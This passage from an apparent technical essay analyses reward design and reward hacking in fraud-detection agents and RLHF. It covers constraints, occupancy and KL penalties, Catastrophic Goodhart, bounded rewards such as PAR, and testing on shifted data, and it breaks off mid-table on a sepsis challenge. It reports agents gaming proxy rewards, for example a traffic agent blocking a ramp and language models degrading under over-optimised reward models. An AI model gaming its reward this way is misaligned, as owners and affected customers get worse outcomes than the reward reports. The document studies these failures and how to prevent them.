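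The solution is to mix the settings at random. If two in seven payments get the aggressive setting, the mixture blocks exactly 10% of honest money and 55% of fraud. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) proves that such a mixture never needs more than m + 1 models for m constraints. But two identical customers can get different decisions. Choosing a single model avoids this but loses the theoretical guarantee.

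Rates cause another difficulty because they count decisions. A tiny change to a model usually changes no decisions, so the gradient of a rate is usually zero and can't guide training. The same paper's method trains the model on a smooth approximation of each constraint but adjusts the multipliers using the actual counts. Each multiplier therefore keeps rising until the model meets the actual limit, even if the approximation is poor.

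### A precision floor turned into a reward

The hand-written reward for eBay's 2025 agent began as a constraint. Qu and colleagues wanted precision at each checkpoint to exceed some level α, with a higher level at the second checkpoint:

$TP/($TP + $FP) > α

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(1 − α)·$TP − α·$FP > 0

Any positive value on the left-hand side satisfies the floor. But the researchers used the left-hand side as the reward and trained the agent to maximise it, saying that this would also maximise $TP minus $FP.

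In the general reward, this means a = 1 − α, b = α and c = d = 0, so the break-even probability is α. The reward is proportional to $TP − $FP only when α = 1/2. The floor was supposed to apply to the average of all blocked payments, but this reward applies it to each one. A payment with a 75% chance of fraud fails an 80% test even if the other blocked payments average 95%.

Suppose four groups of payments, worth $10,000 each, have fraud probabilities of 95%, 75%, 60% and 40%, and all other payments are clearly honest. The table compares maximising the eBay reward with maximising $TP minus $FP subject to the floor.

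| Floor | Method | Blocks | $TP | $FP | Precision | $TP − $FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | eBay reward | the 95% group | $9,500 | $500 | 95% | $9,000 |
| 80% | true constraint | the 95% and 75% groups and half of the 60% group | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% | $15,000 |
| 30% | eBay reward | all four groups | $27,000 | $13,000 | 67.5% | $14,000 |
| 30% | true constraint | the top three groups | $23,000 | $7,000 | 77% | $16,000 |

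Under the eBay reward, an agent with an 80% floor stops less than half the fraud it could stop within that limit. With a 30% floor, it goes too far and blocks the last group, which contains more honest money than fraud.

A Lagrange multiplier would keep the original objective and add the constraint to it:

$TP − $FP + λ·[(1 − α)·$TP − α·$FP]

The break-even probability is then (1 + λα)/(2 + λ), which moves from one half towards α as λ grows. For the 80% floor, λ is 1 and the break-even probability is 60%, so the agent is indifferent about the third group and a mixture of two policies can block half of it. For the 30% floor, λ is 0 because the constraint makes no difference. As λ goes to infinity, only the eBay reward remains. It would be the right reward for an owner who wanted to block no payment with a fraud probability below α.

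The published results don't test the precision floor, because the researchers chose the cut-offs afterwards to reach fixed recall levels. They show that the agent met the other requirement, which was to stop more fraudulent money at the first checkpoint than at the second. On Test S, it stopped between 9.8 and 15.3 times as much at the first checkpoint.

### Whether constraints hold on new data

A classifier can overfit a constraint as easily as it overfits its labels. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues measured this on four data sets and tested a remedy, training the model on one half of the data and setting the multipliers on the other half. The table gives the largest constraint violation on new data, in percentage points, with the error rate in brackets. Both are averages over 100 runs.

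| Task | No constraints | Constraints, all data used for both | Constraints, multipliers set on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 30.0 (14.2%) | 2.2 (17.3%) | under 1 (19.9%) |
| Matching business records | 27.8 (15.6%) | 7.3 (22.2%) | 7.2 (22.1%) |
| High incomes | 7.5 (15.6%) | 1.1 (15.6%) | 0.5 (16.9%) |
| Reoffending | 4.6 (35.3%) | 3.8 (35.3%) | 0.4 (37.8%) |

The constraints compared error rates or selection rates between groups, except in the business task, which mainly required 95% recall in each of 16 countries. Training with constraints reduced violations in every task but seldom removed them on new data. For reoffending, the constraint held on the training data but was violated by 3.8 points on new data, hardly better than with no constraint. Using separate data for the multipliers fixed most of this problem but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

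In the business task, unlike the others, the constraints failed even on the data used to enforce them, so separate data couldn't help. The networks used for incomes and reoffending were larger than necessary, to make overfitting visible. A small network like eBay's should overfit less.

Cotter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between a constraint's value on the separate data and on new data depends on the amount of separate data, not the size of the model. This is a problem when positives are rare. Test S contains 825 frauds, so a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points even if every fraud counted equally. For a country with 50 frauds, the margin would be 11 points.

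A precision floor is harder to guarantee than a recall floor because its denominator, the dollar amount blocked, also depends on the model. In the rearranged form above, a $100 shortfall puts precision ten points below the floor if the agent blocks $1,000, but only one point below if it blocks $10,000.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Companies often limit churn, the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one. This rate constraint needs no labels, and it limits how far the agent moves from an existing policy instead of limiting its results. The argument for it is that people design a proxy with familiar behaviour in mind, and the proxy may stop working once the agent behaves differently.

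*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

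This definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues give for hackability, under which almost every simplified reward is hackable. In the earlier ROC example, an agent trained with false positives at half their correct price has a true gain of 0.32, and one trained at a tenth of the correct price has a true gain of −0.80. If the base policy passes everything, for a gain of 0, only the second agent is reward hacking. If the base policy is the correctly priced agent, with a gain of 0.36, both agents are reward hacking.

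The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r)·[proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the visit counts from earlier expressed as frequencies. Calculating χ² means dividing the frequency of each combination of situation and action under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, averaging these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1.

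Suppose the base policy blocks 2% of every type of payment and the agent blocks 4%. Then χ² is 0.02, and with r = 0.9, a rise of more than 0.06 standard deviations in the proxy reward guarantees that the true reward has improved. If the agent blocks 20%, χ² is 1.65 and the guarantee requires a rise of more than 0.56 standard deviations.

If the trusted base policy never takes some action in some situation, any agent that does is infinitely far from it. A bank's fixed cut-off never blocks payments below it, so the bank would need a base policy with some randomness.

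Developers of language models already use a related penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score highly on a reward model trained on human ratings. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the model's word choices close to those of the original model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio instead of the ratio itself.

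Laidlaw and colleagues argue that similar actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy but moved patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For an agent that makes one decision per recorded payment and can't affect which payments arrive, the distance from the base policy is the same whether it is measured by actions or by the situations they lead to. The two measurements differ once the agent's decisions influence what thieves and customers do next.

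The researchers tested the penalties in five environments. Three came from the study by Pan and colleagues, including the traffic task in which an agent learned to block a highway ramp. The other two were a chatbot, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. An additional network estimated the occupancy distance by learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

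| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

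Every agent ended far below the base policy without a penalty, but all five ended above it with the χ² penalty. The penalty preserved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns.

These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. An owner who could check the true reward would have less need for a proxy.

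### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their agent maximises its result under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. That sounds impossible to compute, but the answer is a short formula. If E is the proxy improvement in standard deviations, the worst true improvement is

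r·E − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E²)

The agent's total departure from the trusted policy has size √χ². The proxy accounts for a part of size E, so by Pythagoras' theorem the remainder has size √(χ² − E²). A reward that has correlation r with the proxy increases by r for each unit of the first part, but the remainder may reduce it.

Suppose the agent blocks 4% of payments instead of 2%, and the proxy improves by 0.1. If r = 0.9, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.046, slightly more than the 0.042 guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. If r = 0.5, the true reward may have fallen by 0.038. Improvement is no longer guaranteed once r drops to about 0.71.

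The researchers compared this max-min method with the occupancy penalty in the same five environments. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the trusted policy at zero. They leave out behaviour in situations the trusted policy never reached.

| Environment | True reward, trusted policy | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, max-min |
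|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method greatly improved the worst case in four environments, but it earned less true reward than the occupancy penalty in three of the five. In the pandemic task, the agent trained with the occupancy penalty scored slightly below the trusted policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Most of that failure came from a poor estimate of the distance. After the network that estimates this distance was trained more, the same penalty scored −11.06, almost the same as max-min.

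All the worst cases are negative, so the formula did not guarantee an improvement in any environment. The max-min agents still improved on the trusted policy in all five. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features had positive worst cases in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but these became slightly negative when the true reward contained a feature missing from the proxy.

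The larger practical problem is choosing r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of four environments, and the resulting agent beat the trusted policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 worked. They picked r by its worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward. The resulting agents all beat the trusted policy, but they say no principled method for choosing r exists yet.

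An owner could instead estimate r by having experts judge a sample of past decisions. If 200 judgments gave a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.76. A few enormous payments in the sample would make the estimate less certain.

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Some policies then stay arbitrarily close to the original policy and earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any more useful.

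Such a policy behaves normally except on very rare occasions, when it produces an outcome with an enormous reward. To raise the average reward by roughly 10, it can produce rewards above a threshold t with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence this requires. The original policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
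|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, extreme outcomes are common enough that the logarithm in the KL divergence penalizes them only slightly, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. The penalty doesn't shrink this way when the tail is light. A χ² penalty avoids this failure if the reward has a finite variance, because a policy can then gain at most √χ² standard deviations of reward. Measuring KL divergence on occupancy instead of actions doesn't prevent the failure.

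The theorem assumes that the proxy's error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the original policy, while the true value has a light tail. The proof for language models also assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final text. Even then, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training might find others that score just as well and are useful.

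The result reverses if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. As long as the true value has no upper limit, the best policy under a weak enough KL penalty can then achieve an arbitrarily high true value.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Yet earlier research found that language models become worse when they optimise a reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the text, in which case even light tails give no protection.

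Financial rewards are more likely to have heavy tails, and the paper warns about them in particular. Limiting each reward to a fixed range, as eBay's 2026 agent does, removes the tail, but a disastrous loss then counts no more than one at the limit. A payment agent trained on records has less scope to exploit its reward than a language model because it can't create a million-dollar payment to block. An agent in live use has more scope if it can increase its recorded savings by letting thieves continue or retry.

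### Several reward models

Developers can also use Lagrange multipliers when they train a language model with several reward models, for example for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They set minimum scores for some and maximise another, instead of adding the scores with fixed weights. If safety has a minimum, its multiplier rises while answers score below that minimum and falls towards zero once they meet it, so the language model gets no further reward for exaggerating features that the safety model scores highly. Developers then have to choose the minimums instead of the weights, which is easier if they can read sample answers at each level.

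Using several reward models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If all of them prefer confident answers, a confidently wrong answer can meet every model's minimum score. A related result from Liu and colleagues' chatbot test gives modest support for using several models. An ensemble, which combines several reward models into one score without constraints, raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for the occupancy penalty.

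### What a constraint leaves unprotected

A constraint restricts only the quantity it specifies. For example, a cap on the total value of honest payments blocked still lets the agent refuse many small payments instead of one large one. A second cap on the number of refusals would prevent this, but the refusals could still all fall on customers in one city, much as the simulated tax audits stayed concentrated under the monotonicity rule. Laidlaw and colleagues object to constrained reinforcement learning because the designer must choose the right constraints instead of the right reward.

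Each added constraint also needs enough examples to enforce it. To guard against the worst mistakes with less data, Cotter and colleagues describe a constraint that requires high accuracy on a small set of cases the system should never get wrong. A bank could use legitimate payments for medicines as this set.

Staying close to a trusted policy protects more, including things nobody thought to list. If χ² is 0.02, the average of any quantity that depends on the recorded situations and actions can change by at most 0.14 standard deviations. But this is weak protection against rare harms. If 1% of payments lead to a complaint, the limit would still allow that rate to rise to 2.4%. If all complaints came from blocked customers, the agent that blocks 4% of payments instead of 2% would double them. Effects outside the record, such as a customer closing an account months later, are not protected.

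## Reshaping the reward

An owner can change the reward an agent learns from instead of restricting the agent. Engineers call this reward shaping, a name they use for two different practices. Potential-based shaping adds reward in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The other practice changes the reward's weights, for example by giving more reward for fraud caught early, and it usually changes which policy is best.

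### Extra reward that cancels out

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add a bonus for each step in the right direction. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, for instance, an agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell used bicycle riding to illustrate the danger of such bonuses. If the agent earns a bonus for riding towards the goal and loses nothing for riding away, it can collect the bonus forever by riding in circles.

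Their remedy starts with a potential Φ, a number for each state that is higher when the agent is closer to success. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

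Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence this term because it depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

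Suppose a thief tries to spend $500 five times on one stolen card, the owner's reward is minus the money actually stolen, and γ is 1. Let the potential be −$500 while a fraudulent $500 payment awaits a decision, and zero otherwise. The shaping term then subtracts $500 from the agent's reward when each attempt arrives and adds $500 when the agent blocks it, so five blocked attempts add nothing in total. A plain $500 bonus for each block would add $2,500.

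Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on an agent that had to cross a small grid while seeing only nearby squares. One bonus rewarded every move closer to the goal but did not penalize moves away. The agent could therefore get about 2.0 in discounted reward by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, roughly what it would get for reaching the goal. In 20 runs with this bonus, the agent never learned the task.

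### Faster learning with the same mistakes

Potential-based shaping amounts to giving the agent a first guess at future reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents, each of which keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. One agent receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with its estimates raised by the state's potential, Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically.

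Whether a potential speeds up learning depends on how good a first guess it is. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, where the agent had to find the only gap in a line of lava, a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. Part of the reason was that final states had a potential of zero, so halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. Avoiding the lava was still the best policy over a whole episode, but the agent had to die in the lava to learn this. In a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned.

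The guarantee covers only the best policy, not which policy training will find or what happens during training. If an owner trained on live payments, the early mistakes would affect real customers.

Potential-based shaping also can't correct a reward that assigns the wrong cost to an error. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the shaped task ranks all policies exactly as the original did, whether or not the potential is accurate. In the earlier ROC example, the reward that counted false positives at a tenth of their true cost led the agent to block 32% of legitimate dollars. Adding any potential to that reward would leave the same policy ranked first.

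If the agent makes a single decision per payment, the episode ends after one step, so shaping adds −Φ(s) to the reward whether the agent blocks or passes the payment. This may steady training a little, but it can't favour either action.

Engineers can also break the guarantee by processing the reward after shaping. Suppose the danger on a card rises by $500 at once and then falls in five steps of $100, so the shaping rewards add up to zero. If the training program limits every reward to between −$200 and $200, the agent loses only $200 when the danger rises but still gains $500 as it falls. It therefore gains $300 from each cycle, which recreates the bicycle problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews when the guarantee still holds under modern training methods, including those that rescale rewards.

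### Paying more for early catches

Bonuses that don't have the potential-based form come with no guarantee that the same course of action will still score best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says that its own rewards, which a language model wrote, lack this guarantee, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best.

The zero-shot reward that a language model wrote for eBay's 2025 agent contains a bonus of this kind. It multiplies the reward for blocking a fraud by 1.2 at the first checkpoint and by 0.9 at the second. At both checkpoints it subtracts 0.5 for passing a fraud and 0.1 for blocking an honest payment. Qu and colleagues had told the model to make the agent block more fraud at the first checkpoint.

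Suppose the second checkpoint would reveal for certain whether a payment is fraudulent, and the training program adds up the rewards from both checkpoints. Waiting would then be ideal for customers, because the agent could stop every fraud without refusing any honest customer. The next table gives the total reward for one payment, ignoring the tiny penalty for blocking payments under $50.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
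|---|---|---|
| Block at the first checkpoint | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Wait for the second checkpoint | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 | 0 |

If the probability of fraud is p, blocking at once earns 1.2p − 0.1(1 − p) and waiting earns 0.4p. Blocking at once wins when

0.8p > 0.1(1 − p)

or when p is above 11.1%. Take 100 payments with a 20% chance of fraud. Blocking them all immediately earns 24 − 8 = 16, while waiting earns 8. Both policies stop all 20 frauds, but the first doubles the reward by refusing 80 honest customers.

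This happens because the reward's multipliers differ, and because the reward penalizes the agent for missing fraud at the first checkpoint even if the agent catches it at the second.

| Version of the reward | Chance of fraud above which the agent blocks at once |
|---|---|
| As written | 11.1% |
| Same multiplier at both checkpoints | 16.7% |
| Miss penalty only for frauds that pass both checkpoints | 25% |
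| Both changes | never |

The few-shot reward has the same two features and a much smaller penalty for refusing honest payments. Under the same assumptions, its threshold is 1.6%.

A real second checkpoint makes mistakes, which gives the agent a legitimate reason to block some payments at the first. For example, the second checkpoint might catch 80% of frauds and wrongly block 2% of honest payments. If the agent gained 1 for a fraud caught at either checkpoint, lost 0.5 for a fraud that got through both and lost 0.1 for an honest payment refused, it should block a payment at the first checkpoint when the probability of fraud is above about 25%. Under the zero-shot reward, it would block the payment there when the probability is above about 8%.

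### When early blocking has real value

Qu and colleagues reply that early detection catches higher-value fraud and that blocking it before the card issuer's check avoids penalties from issuers. If eBay loses money whenever a fraud reaches the issuer, a reward that ignored the cost of waiting would be wrong.

That cost justifies the multipliers only if it is large enough. The zero-shot reward makes an early catch worth 0.8 more than a late one, which is eight times the penalty for refusing an honest payment of the same size. Suppose refusing an honest $100 payment costs $10. An 11% threshold would then be right if each $100 fraud that reached the issuer cost eBay $80, even when eBay stopped it afterwards. If each such fraud cost $2, the right threshold would be 83%, assuming a perfect second checkpoint. If the cost were a fixed charge per fraud, the reward would also need a fixed sum, because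 a multiplier on the amount would overstate the charge for large payments.

An owner who doesn't know the figure could run an experiment. For payments with a chance of fraud between 11% and 83%, the system would block a random half at the first checkpoint and send the rest on. The owner would then compare the total costs of the two groups, including issuer penalties, missed fraud and lost customers. If the group that was sent on costs more, early blocking has value, and the difference estimates how much the reward should add for it.

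If frauds caught late cost no more than frauds caught early, the early bonus can be justified only as a training aid, and the owner can design it to cancel out. The training program could subtract 0.5 from the agent's reward when a fraud moves on to the second checkpoint and add 0.5 back when the fraud leaves it. It can do this because it knows which payments are fraudulent, even though the agent doesn't. Khabibullaev and Dandekar similarly calculated potentials from a full map that their agent couldn't see.

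Nothing in eBay's published results shows that its agents blocked too early, since those results depend on cut-offs chosen after training.

### Four to one at an Italian bank

Designers more often change the weights so that rare frauds have more influence on what an agent learns. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fraud Detection in Highly Imbalanced Financial Data* (2025) used 90,314 transfers from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, of which 3.6% were fraudulent. The agent gained 4 points for flagging a fraud and lost 4 for missing one. It gained 1 point for passing a legitimate transfer and lost 1 for flagging one. The reward did not depend on the transfer amounts.

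The paper compares this agent with gradient-boosted trees, averaging results over ten splits of the data. The two area measures summarise how well a model ranks transfers across all cut-offs, and higher values are better.

| Model | Share of frauds caught | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, cut-off 0.5 | 22.6% | 0.886 | 0.443 |
| Boosted trees with class weights | 45.0% | | |
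| Agent with 4-to-1 rewards | 54.9% | 0.773 | 0.222 |

The paper attributes the agent's higher recall to the asymmetric reward. But that reward implies a break-even probability of (1 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 4 + 1), or 20%, while the unweighted trees flagged a transfer only above 50%, so the two models weighted errors differently. Since the trees ranked transfers much better overall, lowering their cut-off to 20% might have closed or reversed the gap in recall, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

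The bank also required the system to catch about 65% of frauds, so the researchers picked the version of the agent with the highest recall among those that let enough honest transfers through. On a separate test set, this version caught 67% of frauds and wrongly flagged 10% of honest transfers. These figures imply a precision of about 20%, or four honest transfers flagged for every fraud caught. They also imply a score of 82.0 per 100 transfers under the agent's own reward, compared with 81.8 for an agent that flagged nothing. The 4-to-1 reward was a poor proxy for the bank's real goal of a minimum recall.

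The agent did find frauds that the trees missed, and these made up about 30% of all the frauds detected when both models used a cut-off of 0.4. This may have little to do with the reward, because the agent examined up to 18 of a client's transfers together while the trees judged each one separately. Training an ordinary classifier on the same sequences would help to separate the effect of the reward from that of the sequences. On a public set of credit card defaults with only six months of history per client, the trees did better than the agent, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.778 against 0.696.

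### Bounded rewards

A designer can also compress the reward so that extreme values count for less, as the log-amount reward does for large payments. The strongest recent evidence comes from language models trained with RLHF. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first, then flattens out below a fixed limit. Their version, Preference as Reward (PAR), is

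1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for a reference answer to the same prompt, written by the model as it was before this training. The result always lies between 0 and 1. If the two answers score equally it is 0.5, and a lead of 5 points already brings it to 0.993, so the model gains almost nothing by pushing the score higher.

The researchers trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, for one pass through the data with each of several rewards. Another language model then judged how often each trained version's answers beat those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length.

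| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a PAR-like formula, with no lower limit | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the unchanged score, the reward kept rising while the answers became almost worthless. Clipping failed just as completely, perhaps because the limits were tied to the running average and could rise with the inflated scores. A fixed ceiling on the score reduced the damage in a separate test.

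Those figures describe the model at the end of training, so they overstate the gain for a developer who monitors training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the best version saved during training. PAR mainly helps by keeping quality high for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. The benefit also varied between models. Training on the unchanged score eventually ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without PAR.

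Unlike potential-based shaping, bounding the reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a policy gives ordinary answers 99% of the time and otherwise gives one that scores 1,000 points above the reference. Its average score rises by 10, but its average PAR reward rises by only 0.005. The bound therefore removes most of the incentive to seek rare, enormous scores, which are the danger when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. It doesn't correct ordinary errors, because PAR ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as the reward model does.

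In a payment system, the extreme values are often real money. Under $TP minus $FP, the agent that stopped one $5,000 fraud scores 5,000, and the agent that stopped twenty $50 frauds scores 1,000. A limit of $100 per payment reduces the first agent's score to 100 and leaves the second's at 1,000. An owner who wants to protect as many cardholders as possible might welcome this change, but one who could be bankrupted by a few large frauds would not.

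A reward limit can also unintentionally change the penalty for a mistake. The 2026 eBay agent's weights (a = 2, b = 3, c = 2) give a break-even probability of 3/7, or 43%. But wherever refusing an honest payment would incur the full penalty of 3, the agent's reward limit cuts that penalty to 2 and leaves the other two weights unchanged, so the break-even probability falls to 2/6, or 33%.

### Keeping the objectives separate

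All of these methods produce a single number. *Semantic Pareto-DQN* (do Val Lopes and Machado da Silva, 2026) instead gives a fraud agent three separate rewards, for financial results, customer friction and what they call semantic discovery. A language model encodes a written description of each transaction, and the agent uses the encoding to make its decision. The aim is to map the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

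The system is meant to avoid "fraud collapse", in which a model trained on very rare frauds learns to label everything honest. In reported results on online purchases and credit card defaults, it caught more of the rare cases than agents trained on a single combined reward. Higher recall alone doesn't make it a better system, since an agent that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Judging it also requires knowing how many honest customers it refuses to reach that recall, and whether a combined reward with a smaller penalty for false positives would have done as well.

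Keeping objectives separate lets an owner see the available trade-offs before choosing one. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) makes this case for software that sorts security alerts. Its original agent had fixed weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on three objectives, including detection and analysts' workload. The extended version trains on 21 combinations of weights, covering every split in steps of 0.2, and offers a choice of the resulting policies.

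A menu can include policies that would not score highest under any weighted sum. Suppose the earlier agent's cautious setting blocks 2% of honest money and 45% of fraud, its aggressive setting blocks 30% and 80%, and a new middle setting blocks 20% and 60%. The middle setting is on the Pareto frontier, but one of the other two scores higher whatever the weight on false positives. An owner might still want the middle setting if they won't block more than 20% of honest money and won't choose between the other two at random, which would treat identical customers differently.

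The owner still has to choose from the menu, which implies a judgment about how many honest customers it is worth refusing to stop one fraud. Each objective on the menu is also a proxy. If the third reward favoured flagging unusual transactions, for example, an agent could raise it by refusing honest customers who were travelling abroad.

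## Testing the trained agent on data and measures it was not trained on

An agent may score well on past payments because it is good at recognising fraud, because it memorised the cases it trained on, or because it is maximising a reward that its owner specified incorrectly. No single test can distinguish between these explanations.

### What each kind of test can reveal

Testing on new data from the same source, such as a random sample of payments held back from training, can show whether the agent memorised its training data. It can also show whether the agent did well on an earlier test set by luck, if the owner picked it as the best of many on that set. Data from another place or a later time make a harder test, because the customers, the thieves and the record-keeping may be different. An agent that relies on a pattern specific to one place or period can pass the same-source test and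 still fail this one. eBay's test periods reached several months beyond the training data but covered the same marketplace.

Testing on new data can't reveal a bad reward if the owner scores the agent with that same reward. If the reward set the cost of a false positive at a tenth of its true value, the agent may still score high on new payments, because the test uses the same wrong cost. A different measure, such as the number of honest customers refused, can reveal the error. For instance, researchers found the flaw in the earlier health-spending model only when they counted illnesses.

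A 2025 medical competition measured the effects of new data and new places separately. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams tried to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinics in Brazil can give a confirming blood test to only about 5% of patients, so the score was the share of infected patients that an algorithm placed in its top 5%.

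| Hidden data | Median score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, open to repeated entries | 0.279 | |
| New recordings from the same source | 0.275 | −1.4% |
| Second source, similar patients, different machines | 0.236 | −15% |
| Third source, more patients without symptoms | 0.100 | −64% |

A change in the base rate can't explain the fall, because the organisers adjusted the data so that about 2% of the recordings in each set were positive. Choosing patients at random would score 0.05, so the median algorithm was still twice as good as chance on the third source. A test on new recordings from the first source alone would have shown almost none of the fall.

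The choice of measure can also change which system looks best. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examined sepsis alerts using 85,160 patient stays at eight New York hospitals, and found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) can produce worse results in use when staff have limited capacity to respond. This can happen when the algorithm ranks most patients better but makes more mistakes near the top of the list, where staff act.

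### The 2019 sepsis challenge

*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a 2019 competition run by PhysioNet, which publishes medical data. Teams had to predict sepsis six hours ahead from intensive-care records. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States. Teams received the records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, A and B. For testing, the organisers kept back the records of other patients from A and B, and of all the patients from a third system, C.

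In the competition described on PhysioNet's web page *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019), algorithms had to give both a risk number and a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of a patient's stay. The score assigned each cell of the confusion matrix a value that could change with time.

| | Patient develops sepsis | Patient doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | rises to +1 six hours before onset, then falls to 0 three hours after it | −0.05 |
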